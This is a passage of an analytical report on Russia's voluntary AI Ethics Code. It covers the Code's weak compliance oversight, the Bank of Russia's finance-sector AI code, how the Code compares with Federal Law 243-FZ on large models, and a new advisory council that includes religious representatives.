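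The clearest difference is in ethics. Neither announcement gives the AI Development Center an ethics forum, a duty to promote self-regulation or any part in the Code. There is also no sign that it reports signatories. The signatory totals published since its creation, including the current 1,294, come from the AI Alliance.

It is unclear whether the older Center still exists. There seems to be no public notice that it has closed, merged with the new body or transferred its staff. It received a subsidy to support the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", then part of the national programme "Digital Economy". In 2025 that project moved to a new national project, "Data Economy". The move would have been a convenient time to end the subsidy or transfer the Center's work, but that is only a guess from the timing.

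The evidence is better for one part of the work, supporting state-funded AI research centres, which the concept paper assigned to the Center. In 2025, experts from the Analytical Center chose seven such centres for funding, according to spbtech.ru's *Research Center "Strong Artificial Intelligence in Industry"*. Skoltech (2025), one of the winners, names another body, the Strategic Agency for Supporting and Shaping AI Developments, as the competition's supervisor. In its slides, the Economic Development Ministry presents this agency as its own project office. So at least some of this work is now done outside HSE.

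The AI Alliance's website links Sergey Astakhov to both the Center and the Analytical Center, where he is now deputy head of the department for research centres. If he moved from one to the other, he did so by July 2024, almost a year before the new body existed. It is unknown where the rest of the planned 36 staff went. No handover of the national portal, whose registered owner in 2023 was HSE, to another body has come to light.

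### What signing has changed

The Center's fate has made little difference to the Code's day-to-day work, which the Commission handles. According to the AI Alliance's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*, the ethics officers and signatories created the Commission on 30 May 2022, when the Code had "more than four dozen" signatories.

The Commission mostly produces guidance. The AI Alliance's site lists recommendations on the choices a self-driving car faces when it cannot avoid an accident, on algorithms in digital services, on transparency and on digital simulations. In April 2025 the Alliance added a separate ethics code for medicine. *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), an Alliance publication compiled by the Commission's chair, Andrey Neznamov, covers 42 issues, from data privacy to responsibility for the use of AI.

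This material could help a company that wants to behave well but doesn't know how. Some of it, though, is addressed to the public rather than to signatories. Asked whether people can trust generative AI, the Commission sensibly advises them to verify its output and look for primary sources, but its answer includes no guidance for the company that built the system.

Anyone can also use a form on the site to ask the Commission a question or report an unethical use of AI. The Commission promises to review each message and reply, and it publishes answers to the most important and frequent questions. The site doesn't give the number of reports received or show any decision on a complaint against a named organization.

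The working group that is supposed to assess compliance has six listed members, who come from Sberbank, the Skolkovo Foundation, the software company Naumen, the Internet Development Institute and two Moscow technical universities. Six people could not examine hundreds of signatories in any depth. The members are also not independent of the signatories. Neznamov, whose employer was one of the first to sign, belongs to the group.

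The site shows no assessment of any signatory and no case of one being removed for breaking the Code. The Commission may still have acted, since it could settle a case privately or describe it in its yearly report to the Supervisory Board. But outsiders cannot tell which signatories changed how they develop AI and which only filled in the form. HSE University's *Ethics in AI*, for example, says that the university joined in 2021 and that the Code's principles are advisory.

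The obvious objection to this arrangement is that the companies under review also supply the reviewers. Another HSE University project, *Ethical review in the field of AI*, proposes standards for expert review both when developers build a system and when an organization introduces it. One of its aims is to strengthen "state and public control over corporations" to make them transparent and socially responsible. The Code, by contrast, welcomes outside assessment only in special cases and leaves it to the developer to initiate.

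Supporters of the Code see its voluntary nature as a strength. The Global Digital Forum cites it as one reason the Code has spread in Russia and abroad. *Объединения и институты развития, формирующие правила игры* (2026), a partner supplement to the newspaper Vedomosti, describes the Commission's work as a layer of "soft law" that responds to new technology faster than legislation does.

They have a point about speed. The Commission issued its recommendations on digital simulations in spring 2024, more than two years before Russia had an AI law. But fast advice is useful only if companies follow it, and the number of signatures is not evidence that they do. The Commission could answer much of this criticism by publishing even a short report on what a sample of signatories have changed.

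### A second code for finance

Banks can now also sign the Bank of Russia's *Кодекс этики в сфере разработки и применения искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке*, which applies to insurers and other financial firms as well. It contains only recommendations, grouped under five principles: a human-centred approach, fairness, transparency, safety and reliability, and responsible risk management.

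The Bank of Russia's recommendations are more specific than the Code. A customer should be able to refuse to deal with an AI system and speak to an employee instead, and to have an employee review a decision made with AI. Firms should keep a central record of their models, give each a risk level and log incidents. The Bank also recommends that decisions made with AI not take into account race, ethnicity, language, religion or party membership. Unlike the Code's clause on discrimination, this recommendation applies whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

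The state bank VTB signed a memorandum of accession to the Bank of Russia's AI ethics code in August 2026, according to CNews's *ВТБ присоединился к Кодексу этики ИИ Банка России* (2026). VTB had joined the AI Alliance's Code years earlier, so it has now made two voluntary commitments on much the same subject. The second may have more effect because the Bank of Russia supervises the firms it is addressing, and a bank has reason to take its supervisor's advice seriously even when the advice is not binding. The AI Alliance's Commission has no such supervisory power over its signatories.

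### Law 243-FZ

President Putin signed Russia's first AI law, Federal Law 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026. It covers large foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports a threshold of at least one billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. This threshold is low enough to include fairly small models that run on local hardware.

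*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) explains that the law centres on a bargain. A developer can apply for "sovereign" or "national" status for its model, which brings state support and possibly a protected market. In return, the developer must be a Russian company, process and store answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and pass a check that the model conforms to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

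The two kinds of status differ in how much of the model must be Russian. When the bill was before parliament in June, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that a sovereign model had to be developed entirely by a Russian company, while a national one could use open-source components if the key development was Russian. The distinction matters because several leading Russian models build on Chinese ones.

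The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, but most of the practical duties start on 1 March 2027. From then on, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), owners of large models must make it possible to add an AI warning to the images, audio and video their models generate. Websites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let users label such content when they post it, though users do not have to. Developers of sovereign and national models may also train on some copyrighted works without the owner's consent. The law makes violators liable, but the authorities have not yet set specific penalties.

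At the mass signing in September 2024, Senator Irina Rukavishnikova suggested that the Code's norms might become a basis for federal laws. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia thinks about accountability mechanism for AI mistakes* describes an earlier meeting in Innopolis where participants discussed writing an AI ethics code into legislation. The Federation Council's first deputy speaker, Andrey Turchak, attended. The table compares some of the Code's main norms with the law.

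| Subject | The Code | Law 243-FZ |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories, in almost any civilian role in AI | Mainly owners and developers of large models, and large websites |
| Telling people about AI | Recommends it where rights or critical areas of life are at stake | Requires a labelling option, which users may ignore |
| Responsibility for harm | A person or company always answers | Leaves the details to later acts |
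| Values | Human rights and freedoms come first | Conformity with traditional values, for models with special status |
| Russian technology | The Russian text promotes a national school and national tools | Supports domestic models |

The law matches the Code most closely on Russian technology. On other points, it is either weaker than the Code or addresses something else. There is therefore little sign that the Code's ethical norms were the basis for the law, and the government's long-standing technology policy more easily explains the law's support for domestic models.

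An earlier draft, published for consultation in March 2026, was closer to the Code's subject. It dealt with individual rights and divided duties between suppliers and users of AI models. Lawyers and businesses attacked it as badly drafted. The critics included a presidential council on civil legislation, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June the government had replaced it with the narrower bill, which dropped mandatory labelling and postponed the question of who is responsible for what a model produces.

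Rukavishnikova said only that the norms might become a basis for law in the future, and they still could. According to the Vedomosti supplement, the law leaves matters to later regulations in more than a dozen places. Experts are still debating who should be responsible for an AI agent's mistakes and whether high-risk systems need audits. The Code already takes a position on the first question.

For now, the law affects few signatories as developers. Kuteynikov and Popovets name Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS as the leading developers of Russian foundation models, and all four have signed the Code. For most other signatories, including the small software firms that joined in 2025, the Code still covers questions that the law leaves open. But signing gives them no advantage under the law, because the state support it provides depends on a model's origin, location and values.

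### Officials and the advisory council

In a youth festival lecture two weeks after the law took effect, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko urged critical thinking in the use of AI, RT reported. He quoted the Code on human responsibility, a natural choice because the Code states this principle in one plain sentence and the law has left much of the subject for later. However, quoting the Code did not commit the government to anything.

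After the September 2025 signing, the AI Alliance also announced an AI Ethics Advisory Council, which gives religious organizations a formal place in the discussion. The council has 30 members, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*. Seven represent religious organizations. Of these, five are from Russian Orthodox bodies, one is a mufti and one is a rabbi. The other 23 are the Commission's 22 full members and its executive secretary, so the council adds a religious point of view but has little independence from the people who already run the Code.

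The council has its own form for questions and suggestions about the moral side of technology. Its stated purpose is to keep progress in harmony with "the spiritual foundations of society". This language is much closer to the new law than to the Code, which emphasizes human rights.

The Orthodox Church is also developing its own position on AI. In October 2026 its governing Synod assigned the task to its commission on bioethics and high technology, according to RIA Novosti's *В РПЦ выработают церковную позицию по ИИ* (2026). The commission's secretary, Archpriest Alexander Abramov, sits on the advisory council. Radonezh's *Представители Сбербанка и Синодальной комиссии по биоэтике и высоким технологиям обсудили моральные вызовы* (2026) reported that he met Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank on 28 November to discuss, among other things, how developers could take the Church's position into account.

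It is unclear whether the council will influence the values check the law requires. Tatyana Matveeva, the presidential official who spoke at the 2021 and 2024 signings, said in October 2026 that the regulations were still being prepared, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Under the proposal that Kuteynikov and Popovets describe, accredited laboratories would question each model and try to get around its safeguards, and the Ministry of Digital Development would make the final decision. The ministry is drafting the rules with the FSB security service and the agency for technical security. It plans to develop the test with industry, so Sber and Yandex could help write a test that their own models must pass.
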